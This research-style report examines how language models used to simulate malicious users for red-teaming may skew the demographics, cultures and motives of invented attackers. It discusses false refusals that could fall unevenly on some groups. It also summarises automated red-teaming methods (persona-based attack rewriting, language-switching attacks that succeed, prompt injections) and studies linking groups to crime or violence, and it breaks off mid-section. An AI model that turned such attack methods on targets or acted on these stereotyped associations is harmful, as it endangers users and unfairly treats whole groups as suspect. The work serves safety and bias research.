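# Demographic and cultural skew in attackers simulated by language models

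## What simulated attackers are and how skew could reach users

Companies test their AI language models with simulated attacks before release. A tester plays a user who wants help with something harmful, and the company studies how the model responds and trains it to refuse. People used to write nearly all of these attacks, but language models now write many of them and sometimes invent the users too. The models draw on whatever links between kinds of people and kinds of wrongdoing their training text contained.

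A developer might ask a model to invent 1,000 malicious users, each with a name, an age, an occupation, a home town, a motive and a level of technical skill. The developer has the model write an attack for each user, counts how many attacks work, and keeps the successful ones as training examples, but nobody checks who is on the list. Most of the fraudsters might come from one country and most of the extremists from one religion, or, if the model's maker trained it hard against such stereotypes, the users might be mostly suburban accountants. The developer could not detect either skew from the number of successful attacks.

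A *simulated adversary* is a language model instructed to act as a user who seeks harmful help, and an *adversary persona* is the written description of the person it plays. The *target model* is the model under attack. *Skew* is a difference between the make-up of a set of simulated adversaries and a stated standard of comparison, such as records of real misuse. Skew can follow a familiar stereotype. *Overcorrection* is skew in the other direction, where the set departs from a stereotype further than the standard supports.

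### From human testers to models attacking models

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), the practice began in American military simulations of the 1960s, which were meant to anticipate Soviet threats. It later spread to cybersecurity and then to AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as structured probing of AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a more sociological style of red-teaming, adopts that definition.

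Red teaming's military origins still matter. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, argue that the field inherited a view of harm as something a hostile actor does to a system. Harms with no hostile actor, such as a model marginalising a dialect, don't fit this view well. The view also requires red teamers to imagine what an attacker is like.

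At first, people wrote the attacks themselves. Anthropic released 38,961 of these attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The experiments covered models of three sizes. Among models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, the larger ones were harder to attack, so people had to do more work to find each failure.

The same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model as the attacker in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model generated test questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier picked out the harmful answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. It generated half a million of them from a bland instruction to list questions one might ask someone, and 3.7% (18,444) drew offensive replies.

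The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for replies the classifier rated as more likely to be offensive. A penalty limited how far the attacker's writing drifted from its original style. At the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Training had reinforced questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, because they worked well.

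None of these questions came with a persona, but the study still illustrates both of the main ways a set of simulated adversaries can become skewed. One is the attacker model's own bias, which Perez and colleagues warned would favour some demographics and topics over others. As a partial remedy, they generated hundreds of thousands of samples, reasoning that these would include some from every category. This works for finding rare failures. A kind of attack with a probability of one in 100,000 should turn up about five times in half a million tries. But generating more samples doesn't change the proportions, which matter once the attacks become training data.

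The other way is selection. The reward caused the attacker's focus on invisibility, which was not there at the start. Even a perfectly balanced set of 1,000 personas could become just as narrow if the developer keeps only those whose attacks succeed, because the remaining personas would reflect the kinds of attack that work on the target model.

### How laboratories use simulated users now

By 2026 simulated users were a routine part of testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied those models in September, describes long test conversations in which a synthetic user gradually tries to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic's policy experts write the user's persona, objectives and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the user's messages. The tests for covert influence campaigns use sixteen scenarios,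 with ten conversations each. Because the experts choose the personas, any skew in who the attackers are starts with them.

A separate test in the same report gives the model more freedom. Anthropic instructs a version of the model without safeguards to simulate a human red-teamer who wants help with cyberattacks. The simulated attacker can make 400 calls to the target, and after a refusal it can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

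Outside researchers can do similar work with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. An "auditor" model plays the users and simulates the target model's software tools, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. The scenarios test the target for deception and other misbehaviour as well as cooperation with harmful requests, so not every simulated user is malicious. Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

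Petri's developers ran into a small version of the problem of the 1,000 users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that vague instructions often led the auditor to fill in details unrealistically. To stop target models from noticing that they were in a test, the developers made changes that included adding more background and "specific and varied names and locations" to the instructions. They also added a classifier that checks each auditor turn and triggers a rewrite if the turn looks implausible. On Claude models, the revised instructions and the classifier together cut the rate of noticing by a median of 47.3%. But the classifier only judges whether one simulated user behaves believably, so a thousand attackers could all pass it and still be the same sort of person.

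OpenAI has disclosed the most about using model-written attacks in training. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained against a population of defender models. The attacker earned reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned it for resisting and still finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to every production model since GPT-5.3. The attacks were prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in a web page, file or email that the model reads while working for somebody else. This work shows that model-written attacks reach production training, but it shows nothing about who the imagined attackers are, because an injection needs no persona.

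### Refusal and its two errors

Safety training teaches a model which requests to decline. Developers typically show it harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless ones paired with useful answers, or let it answer freely and reward the answers that a grader approves. Either way, the model learns the boundary from examples and can make two kinds of error. *Harmful compliance* is giving real help with a harmful request, and *false refusal* is declining a request that is safe to answer.

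When a model gives fewer harmful responses, it tends to refuse more benign requests, and vice versa. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with the standing instructions of its consumer app, the share of harmful requests that the model handled harmlessly rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, while refusals of benign requests rose from none to 0.34%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests but handled harmful ones slightly less well than its predecessor.

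These are averages over many topics and languages, so they can hide large differences between groups. A model with an overall false refusal rate of 0.34% could still refuse a third of the benign requests from a group that sends one request in a hundred.

Developers can also deliberately make refusal depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse more broadly when a user is flagged as potentially high risk, which may well be sensible. Skewed simulated attackers could lead a model to do something similar by accident, because of a user's name or dialect.

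### Four links from persona to refusal

For skew to reach users, it has to carry over from the persona to the attack prompts, then into the training data, and finally into the model's refusals. Each step could fail for a different reason. No published study appears to have traced skew through all of them, so the full sequence is a hypothesis.

Skew can reach users only if the personas are skewed to begin with, which is most likely when a developer asks for "malicious users" and leaves the rest to the model. A developer who specifies the ages, countries and motives leaves much less to the model, but the model still pairs motives with countries unless the developer specifies the combinations too.

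Next, the persona has to affect the wording of the attack prompt, and often it will not. A one-line request for a poison recipe reads the same whether the persona behind it is a pensioner in Leeds or a student in Lagos, and the target model never receives the persona's description unless it appears in the prompt. Skew reaches the target model through an *identity cue*, which is a stated identity, a name, a dialect, a language, or anything else in a prompt that suggests who the user is. Personas like those given to the attacker model in *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) are meant to shape tone, motive and pretext, which gives cues more chances to appear. Long conversations probably add further chances.

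The prompts must then be added to the training data, with a label that teaches the model to refuse them. OpenAI's work shows that developers do this with prompt injections. It is an inference that they also do it with attacks written from personas, because Anthropic presents its synthetic users as a test. Skew could also reach users through testing. Developers fix the failures they find, but they won't find the failures that a kind of attacker nobody simulated would have exposed. The model will then probably comply with harmful requests from real people who attack that way.

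Finally, the target model has to learn to treat the cue as a sign of danger. Whether it does depends as much on the harmless examples as on the attacks. Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and names from a certain country appear in 300 of the harmful ones and 30 of the harmless ones. Then 91% of the prompts with such a name are harmful, against 42% of the rest, so the name helps predict whether a prompt is harmful. Adding such names to another 270 of the harmless prompts makes both figures 50%, and the name no longer predicts anything. A *benign twin*, a harmless request that shares the topic, wording or identity cues of a harmful one, is meant to remove this kind of correlation.

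This last link is arguably weak even without benign twins, because a capable model can read the request, which is nearly always a better guide to harm than the requester's name. If so, a skewed cue would have little effect on how the model handles a harmless question about soup. It would matter most for ambiguous requests, such as questions about medication doses or how a particular lock works, where even a weak cue could decide the response. OpenAI's defenders also earned reward for completing the legitimate task, which discourages learning to refuse on weak evidence.

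### Kinds of skew

Some kinds of skew reach users more easily than others. Demographic skew, meaning skew in the age, sex, ethnicity, religion or nationality of the invented attackers, is probably the first kind that comes to mind. It has the most difficulty reaching users because it needs both an identity cue at the second link and a lack of balancing examples at the fourth.

Skew in culture and language reaches users more easily, because the language of a prompt is an identity cue. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts and come from institutions in the Global North. Translating prompts only partly fixes this. Anthropic's single-message tests cover seven languages, including Hindi, Korean and Arabic, but a prompt in fluent Korean can still describe an American's scheme in an American's manner. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and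 colleagues that multilingual is not the same as multicultural. Another had found that sentences that switch languages between phrases worked well as attacks on models that were safe in any single language. A test set without such sentences misses this weakness. But many bilingual people write this way every day, so a training set that contains such sentences only as attacks could teach a model to treat an ordinary way of writing as suspect.

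Simulated attackers also have an assumed motive and level of skill. A model told to imitate a professional red-teamer will presumably be persistent and technically able, which suits a test of cyber defences but is of little use for simulating a jealous ex-partner with no technical knowledge. Motive affects how visible the harm is. Anthropic's newer influence-campaign tests include users whose requests look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or sorting posts, and who reveal their deceptive purpose gradually. Tests in which every attacker announces bad intentions would miss such users.

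The last kind of skew is in which harms people think of, and it has the most direct evidence of how it arises. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Ten reused existing datasets and so tended to inherit their categories of harm. One of the ten concentrated on illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Another practitioner, building a dataset about stigmas, kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and "to people who live in the US". Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews can't establish how common such choices are inside the large laboratories. This skew doesn't depend on a persona or an identity cue, because it affects what the requests are about, and any harm that nobody listed is missing from both the tests and the training data.

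## How an attacker persona is generated, scored and kept

PersonaTeaming adds personas to an older kind of automated search. A language model invents a person to suit each harmful request, then rewrites the request as that person might put it. The method's developers, at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, published the instructions they gave the model, so anyone can check them for assumptions about attackers.

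### Attack grids without personas

Automated attackers tend to find one trick that works and repeat it, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did with invisibility. To prevent this, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into a grid of ten categories of harm, such as fraud, by ten styles of attack, such as role play, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. In each round, the program picks a prompt and a different cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. The target model answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the less safe answer. The judge has instructions to ignore the prompts, so who seems to be asking should not affect its decision.

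The program picks the new cell before the model writes anything. Samvelyan and colleagues say this is partly because the model could otherwise neglect entire categories. Picking the cell first is a way to counter skew, although they applied it to harms and styles, not to people.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, two small Meta models from 2023 and 2024. The team also fine-tuned models on attacks from this search, which used no personas. The fine-tuning made the models harder to attack without reducing their general abilities.

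*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts. A judge model estimates the probability that the target's answer is unsafe, and the method keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. Against Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, it collected about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for the earlier version.

Neither grid has a dimension for who is asking. A prompt includes the asker's identity only if the writing model adds it unasked, so the prompts can have little demographic skew. But a developer who used only these grids would never learn whether the target model treats a pensioner and a student differently.

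### What goes into a persona

Deng, Kim and colleagues added personas to RainbowPlus in *Persona Teaming* (September 2025) and published a longer paper in May 2026. They used two kinds of persona. An "expert red-teamer" has a title such as "social manipulator", as well as a name, age, occupation, location, professional background and behavioural traits. A "regular user" has a much longer profile that adds sex, ethnicity, race, Hispanic origin, city, state, political views, religion, party identification and total wealth.

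The regular user's form limits the personas the model can generate. It has a field for state, and the options for party identification are Democrat, Republican and Independent, so a shopkeeper in Lagos does not fit. The only options for religion are "None" and "Religious", so a Muslim and a Methodist get the same entry unless the model adds detail in the biography. The expert's form has no fields for sex, race or religion. These can only appear through the name, location and life story, which makes them harder to count.

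Deng and colleagues wrote four personas by hand. The two experts are men, one a political consultant in Washington and the other a Russian historian in Moscow who reinterprets the past in ways that suit the old Eastern bloc. The two regular users are women, a white stay-at-home mother in Texas and a Japanese yoga instructor in Pittsburgh. They used these personas as worked examples in the instructions for generating new ones, so each request for a new expert presumably included two male political persuaders. The researchers warn that such examples may prime the generator, but they did not test how much.

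### Generating, scoring and keeping

A round starts with a harmful request from HarmBench, a public collection used for testing models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, generates a persona from the request. For an expert, the instructions specify someone who would be "particularly effective at generating harmful variations" of it. For a regular user, they specify an ordinary person, such as a student, parent, worker or retiree, with random but plausible details. They repeat several times that this person must not be a specialist, because models tended to produce specialists anyway.

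A language model asked for random details still produces the ones its training makes likely, so they are not random. Requiring the details to be plausible pushes it further towards the typical case.

Next, GPT-4o acts as a judge and rates how suitable the persona is for the request, from 0 (not suitable at all) through 0.5 (somewhat suitable) to 1 (perfectly suitable). The instructions list four criteria:

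- the persona's background and expertise
- their behavioural traits
- how well their skills match the request
- whether they would bring an unusual angle

The judge rates the current persona and the new one against the same request. If the new persona scores the same or higher, it replaces the current one. Deng and colleagues report that replacing the current persona on ties keeps the search from settling on one high-scoring persona during a long run. GPT-4o then rewrites the request in the voice of the persona that was kept.

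This judge scores a persona before anyone has tried the attack and never revises the score based on the results, whereas the grid methods score an attack by what the target model did. If the judge's scores reflect a wrong idea of who makes a good attacker, nothing in the persona contest will correct them. The judge is also instructed to return only the number, so developers have no stated reasons to check.

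The new persona would probably replace the current one in most rounds even without the tie rule, because GPT-4o has just written it for the request at hand, while the current one may have been written for an earlier and quite different request. The 2025 experiments ran for 200 rounds and produced 200 distinct expert personas, which is consistent with GPT-4o writing a new one every round. Neither paper reports how often the new persona replaced the current one, and that rate matters a good deal to how much the judge could concentrate any skew.

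### What the personas changed

The 2025 paper used GPT-4o as writer, judge and only target. The 2026 paper kept GPT-4o as writer and judge but tested six targets, all from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every condition used the same selection of up to 150 HarmBench requests. The table gives averages over the six targets. The diversity score is one minus a measure of how many words the prompts share, so a higher score means more varied wording.

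| Condition | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With the political strategist | 21.0% | 0.553 |
| With the historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With the stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With the yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With generated users | 16.0% | 0.670 |
| Generated experts without the grid | 19.0% | 0.510 |
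| Generated users without the grid | 14.2% | 0.535 |

Generated expert personas raised the success rate by nearly half and made the wording more varied. Generated user personas hardly changed the success rate but produced the most varied wording. These rates are much lower than Rainbow Teaming's 92%, but they are calculated differently. Deng and colleagues divide by every attack attempted, while Rainbow Teaming's figure covers only the prompts kept after selection.

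The gains from adding personas to RainbowPlus are uneven. Every persona beat the baseline when GPT-4o was the only target, but both handwritten user personas fell below it across six targets. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated expert personas and RainbowPlus without personas both scored 19%.

Deng and colleagues interpret the results to mean that stated motives and goals drive success, while demographic details and everyday circumstances drive variety. They call this answer preliminary, probably rightly, because expert and user personas differ in motive, skill, occupation and length all at once, and no condition changed the motive while holding the identity fixed. The best persona, the Russian historian, may owe its success to something else. The 2025 paper suggests that this persona worked by moving requests into an earlier historical period, an attack style that RainbowPlus already used.

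The variety half of the claim has similar trouble. The stay-at-home mother came with a full set of demographic details, yet her prompts were less varied than the baseline's. Generated experts had few such details and were about as varied as the yoga instructor. Having many different personas may matter as much for variety as what is in them. (The averages for the handwritten personas also run slightly higher than the paper's own model-by-model figures imply. For the strategist those figures average about 0.50, not 0.553.)

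If the reading about motives is right, developers could drop most demographic labels from their attackers without making the attacks much less effective. But they could no longer check whether a model responds differently to different people, which is the reason Deng and colleagues give for including identities.

The experiments show that a persona can leave an identity cue in the attack itself. The researchers looked for the terms that best distinguished successful prompts from unsuccessful ones. For the stay-at-home mother, the top ten included a phrase with the word "mom", and at least one successful attack stated her role outright. For generated users, the top ten included words about storytelling and persuasion but none about identity. This is weak evidence that cues were absent, because the users changed constantly and no single identity would come up often enough to reach the top ten.

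Neither paper reports a count of the generated personas by sex, race, religion or nationality. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas can "at times be fairly stereotypical", and they advise others to review which identities a set of personas includes, how it depicts them and who is missing. They could easily have done this for their own set, since the regular user's form records most of the relevant facts. Without that count, outsiders can't tell whether the set of 200 experts was skewed, or in which direction.

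### Where a stereotype can enter

Stereotypes can enter as soon as the model invents a person. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how models picture an antisocial person. They gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked for a person to match each set, including gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Then they changed the answers to produce the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, and left the other traits unchanged.

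With the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the non-binary share of the personas rose from 29% to 89% and the share of men fell from 45% to 6%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the non-binary share rose from 3% to 97%. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of men rose from 78% to 94%, while the gender mix from GPT-3.5 barely changed. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and they worry that the models are treating those identities as a disorder.

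A high psychoticism score does not necessarily indicate a wish to do harm, since earlier research also ties it to creativity and weaker religious belief. The models may therefore have been describing unconventional people more than dangerous ones. All five models are also at least two years old. Still, GPT-4o generated PersonaTeaming's attackers, and the result makes it hard to predict the direction of a skew. A developer who expected the stereotype of a young male offender would have been right about one of these models and badly wrong about two others.

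A persona's occupation also affects its demographics. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of models used in hiring, asked models to make up names for workers in different jobs. The models rarely gave women's names to orthopaedic surgeons but mostly gave them to obstetricians and gynaecologists. The audit also warns that models may keep leaving out names associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for historically disadvantaged groups.

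Even a fair judge would pass on the generator's pairings of people and jobs. When a request is about chemicals, the judge can reasonably score a chemist higher than other personas. If the generator makes most of its chemists men, the judge will then keep mostly men, even if sex has no effect on its scores.

The judge may also be unfair. "Fit" between a person and a harm is loosely defined, so a judge can easily score it by favouring the person one would expect. No published study appears to have tested whether models do this when they rate people's suitability to cause harm, though studies in which a model has to choose the offender in a crime story come closer. The best available analogy is hiring, where a model rates how well a person suits a job.

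The hiring evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) found that GPT-4o scored men and women almost equally but under-scored some racial groups, with an impact ratio of 0.774. This ratio is a group's rate of favourable scores divided by that of the best-scoring group, and in American practice a value below 0.8 is a warning sign. However, the margin of error extended above 0.8, and the paper argued for a purpose-built scorer over general models.

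*Can AI Judge You?* found little or no bias between groups on average when models had a clear job description to score against. One exception was Nemotron, an Nvidia model, which gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that a model matching freelancers to work gave the same experience, skills and rates different weight depending on the person's group, though these effects were small compared with those of the qualifications themselves.

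PersonaTeaming's judge uses four general criteria and has nothing like a job description, so it probably has more room for bias than the hiring models in the reassuring result. But rating suitability for harm means looking for bad qualities, and a model trained to avoid insulting any group might avoid linking a group to those qualities, or might be biased in the opposite direction. We can't tell which happens from the comparison with hiring.

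Even a modest skew in the generator can grow if the judge shares it. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the generator proposes someone from group A 60% of the time and someone from group B 40% of the time, and the judge always scores A above B. The first persona is kept by default. After that, anyone from A displaces anyone from B, and nobody from B can displace anyone from A. The only way to end up with a persona from B is to draw B every single time, so after n draws the kept persona comes from A with probability

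1 − 0.4ⁿ

That gives 0.60 after one draw, 0.84 after two and 0.936 after three. The increase comes entirely from the judge, because the generator's share does not change.

This assumes that the draws are independent, with the same 60% chance each time, and that the winner carries over from one draw to the next. It also assumes that the judge's preference is absolute and holds for every request in the run. PersonaTeaming does carry the winner over, but the request changes between rounds and each new persona is written to suit the new request. If the judge favors one group for fraud and another for extremism, an advantage gained in one round disappears in the next.

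Ties weaken the effect too, because the newcomer wins them under a rule meant to keep the search moving. Suppose half of B's challenges to A end in a tie, and A wins every other contest between them. Then A's share levels off at 75% instead of approaching 100%. If every contest is a tie, the kept persona is always the latest one, and A stays at 60%. Ties may well be common, because a model asked for a score between 0 and 1 is likely to use only a few round values.

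If the judge instead always scored B above A, perhaps because its training against a stereotype had gone too far, A's share would be 0.6ⁿ, or 60%, 36% and 21.6% for n = 1, 2 and 3. The group that the generator proposed most often would become a small minority of the attackers, which would be an overcorrection if A's original 60% matched the standard of comparison.

### Choosing the identities in advance

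None of this can happen if personas from different groups never compete. Rainbow Teaming's grid already separates harms this way, so a fraud prompt can't replace a prompt about violence. A developer could add identity as another dimension of the grid and keep the best attacks within each group. PersonaTeaming keeps the RainbowPlus grid but leaves personas outside it, so they compete with one another.

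Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation*, chose the personas' identities themselves instead of leaving the choice to the model. To get posts for testing systems that detect hate speech, they set up 19 personas from fixed lists of ages, religions, jobs, countries, political views and other attributes, with extra attention to marginalised groups. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote social media posts in which each persona agreed or disagreed with a hateful statement.

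The posts arguing against hate are benign but closely resemble the hateful ones. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, correctly labelled 86% to 97% of the hateful posts but only 20% to 53% of the posts arguing against hate, so a test set of hateful posts alone would have overstated their accuracy.

Even though the personas were chosen in advance, the model's output still determined how each one behaved. Baptist personas were more prone to strongly hateful posts, while Protestant personas tended to oppose hate, even though Baptists are Protestants. GPT-4 Turbo may have associated the two labels with different attitudes. But the 19 personas covered eight religious categories, with only two or three in each, so the difference could equally come from their age, country or politics. Either way, a developer who kept only the most hateful posts would end up with a larger share of Baptists than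 in the original list.

Kumar and colleagues also tested how much of a persona can be inferred from its text. They gave GPT-4 Turbo five posts by the same persona and asked it to guess the author's attributes. It guessed age group and immigrant status correctly more than half the time each. The age result is stronger evidence, because there were four age groups and guessing evenly among them would be right a quarter of the time. Immigrant status has only two values, so a score a little above half could be luck. At least some identity cues are therefore detectable even in short posts.

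*VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, goes further in separating identity from risk. Its simulated users are not attackers, but attacker personas could be built the same way. Clinicians first decided how many of the 100 personas would be at high, medium, low and no risk. The developers then assigned age, gender, financial stress and the other characteristics at random and independently of one another, so one group could be more at risk than another only by chance. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 supplied only biographical details and sample phrases, and clinicians checked the finished list.

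Assigning traits independently creates combinations that are rare among real people, and Amidei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models became more biased when given such personas. The stereotype can also return when the model starts to speak as the persona. According to *VERA-MH*, this risk is greatest for people who belong to several groups at once.

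## Whom language models cast as offenders

Nobody appears to have published a count of the identities that language models give to invented hackers, scammers or extremists. The closest evidence comes from crime stories written by models. As with an attacker persona, the prompt specifies the crime and the model invents the offender, but the crimes are ordinary, such as robbery and drink-driving.

### Crime stories and arrest figures

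Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024), in *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 for 500-word stories about a person who had committed a crime. Each model wrote 100 stories for each of six crimes, 2,400 in total: robbery, fraud, murder, drug abuse violations, driving under the influence and vandalism. The same four models then read the stories and listed each offender's gender, age, ethnicity and race. The average gap between these results and FBI arrest figures was 54% for gender, 28% for race and 17% for age.

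| Model | Gender gap | Race gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 45% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57% | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 24% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72% | 24% | 13% |

Mirza and colleagues describe these scores as standard deviations from the real-world data, so large gaps count for more than they would in a simple average. Llama 3, for example, scored 72% for gender, although it was off by 60 to 75 points on five crimes and by about 43 on robbery, which would average 70 at most. The scores also don't show which way each model leaned.

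Gemini 1.5 Pro cast far fewer men as offenders than arrest figures would suggest. For every crime except murder, 96% of its offenders were women, although men made up 74% of the people arrested for driving under the influence and 64% of those arrested for fraud. Its murderers were 53% male, compared with 88% of people arrested for murder. Llama 3 also cast too few men. Claude 3 Opus, which Mirza and colleagues call more balanced, cast far too few men for fraud, murder and robbery and somewhat too many for the other three crimes, so its balance comes from errors in opposite directions.

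Mirza and colleagues report that GPT-4o, which came closest to the arrest figures, cast too many men as offenders, but it must have cast far too few as murderers. Its share of men among murderers differed from the arrest figure by more than 35 points, and because the arrest figure is 88%, the model's share could only have been lower. The same reasoning applies to the other three models, so all four portrayed murderers as male less often than the arrest figures would suggest.

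Gemini cast offenders as white much less often than the arrest figures would suggest, while the other three models generally did so more often. (According to the paper's discussion, all four overrepresented white people, but its conclusion excludes Gemini, and the detailed results support the conclusion.) Two developers using different models could therefore get sets of offenders skewed in opposite directions.

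GPT-4o, which also wrote PersonaTeaming's attackers, cast mostly men as offenders for most of these crimes. But in the study by Amidei and colleagues, almost none of its antisocial characters were men, so it does not seem to link wrongdoing consistently to one gender.

### How far to trust the comparison

The study's biggest problem is the wording of its prompt, which states that race, ethnicity, age and gender "should not play a role" but then requests these details "so that my government can help them". The first phrase raises the issue of fairness and the second presents the offender as someone who needs help. Either could push a model towards sympathetic or unexpected characters. A developer asking for malicious users would presumably word the prompt very differently.

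The study also lacks a control. A model that writes mostly about women will write mostly about women who commit crimes, whatever it has learned about crime. Mirza and colleagues did ask the same models for "inspiring" stories about 20 occupations, which provide a partial check. Only 1% of Gemini's software engineers were men, compared with 80% in American labour statistics, and Claude 3 Opus wrote no male chief executives. But most of the models' butchers, farmers and firefighters were men, so the models didn't write mostly about women in every role.

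Amidei and colleagues found that the people language models invent are disproportionately young, educated, white, Western, heterosexual and politically progressive. If a developer's simulated hackers are mostly young, white and educated, the model may just be producing its usual sort of person. The developer would have to compare the hackers with harmless characters from the same model to find a skew specific to offenders.

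The race results are less reliable than the gender results, partly because people checked only the gender labels. The study sorted offenders into Black, white and Asian, so it can't show whether a model disproportionately casts offenders as Arab or Native American. The instructions for labelling the stories also included a sample answer, a 30-year-old Hispanic white man, which might have influenced the labels in unclear cases.

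FBI arrest data is also an imperfect benchmark, because arrests depend on whom the police pursue as well as on who offends, and the prompt did not set the stories in the United States. The stories can therefore differ from the FBI data without misrepresenting who offends. Still, the large gender differences between models are probably real, at least for this prompt. A story's pronouns usually make a character's gender clear, and no plausible labelling error would turn a mostly male group into one that is 96% female.

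OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes simple tests in which the model continued a sentence about a criminal or a police suspect. Staff reviewed at least 100 continuations of each. The criminals were mostly men, and their crimes ranged from shootings to cybercrime. The model most often described the suspects as "white" or "black". The report notes that men accounted for 73% of American arrests in 2017, and that Black people accounted for 27% of arrests but 13% of the population. It also warns that a word other than "suspect" might give a different result.

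In an early experiment described in the same report, researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained separate copies of GPT-2 on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts. Each copy's writing mostly matched the ideology it was trained on. Because the researchers chose the ideologies, the experiment doesn't show which kind of extremist GPT-2 would portray by default.

### A larger set of invented people

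*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both recent when the study came out in May. Claude Opus 4.6 also plays Anthropic's simulated users.

Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a low income or a religion, and one of 36 situations, such as playing chess. The model had to invent the rest. Three small models, two of which were also among the 23 tested, then labeled the character's age, gender, religion, education and other attributes in each story, using "unknown" where the story gave no clear evidence. When the researchers checked 30 stories by hand, these labels contradicted the human reading 4.8% of the time.

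The team found 1,580 pairs of attributes that occurred together unusually often. A panel of 247 people in Britain judged whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and about 15% did by the panel's median rating. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairs. Larger and more capable models were no better than the others.

The measure of "unusually often" is called lift:

lift = P(trait B, given trait A) ÷ P(trait B)

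A lift of 1 means that trait B is as common among characters with trait A as among all characters. Le Jeune and colleagues kept pairs of traits with a lift of at least 2 that also passed a statistical test. For example, they report a lift of 8.8 for Jewish characters among those who work in business, finance or law, a link that 12 of the 23 models produced. If 1% of characters were Jewish across all the stories in which the prompt set a profession, a lift of 8.8 would mean that 8.8% of characters in those jobs were Jewish. Despite this strong association, more than nine in ten of them would not be Jewish.

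The lift also depends on which attribute the prompt sets. When the prompt made the character Jewish and left the job open, the lift for a job in business, finance or law was only 2.4. Lift computed from a single set of stories would be the same in both directions, but these figures come from different sets. For simulated attackers, the relevant case is a prompt that sets the wrongdoing and lets the model choose who commits it.

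The harmful pairs a model produced varied with the language of the prompt, and about half appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while stories linked rural life to illiteracy almost entirely in languages that models associate with developing countries. A developer who checked a set of English-speaking attackers would therefore learn little about attackers generated in Arabic or Hindi.

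Four of the 36 situations involve misconduct: going to jail, an arrest for drunk driving, robbing a grocery store and cheating on an exam. Together they account for about 73,000 stories, thirty times as many as in the crime-story study. But Le Jeune and colleagues analyzed all 36 situations together, so their findings are about invented people in general, not offenders in particular.

The stories are public, so anyone could analyze the offenders separately. The same data would supply the missing control, since the models wrote about robbers and chess players from the same template. Such an analysis would still be limited because the template calls for a lot of demographic detail, which a request for an attack might not, and because the prompt already specifies one of each character's attributes.

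### Muslims and violence

Researchers have studied the casting of Muslims as offenders for longer than that of any other group. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They classed 66 of the continuations as violent, compared with about 15% when the prompt named Christians instead. When they asked GPT-3 to complete an analogy containing the word "Muslim", it gave "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time.

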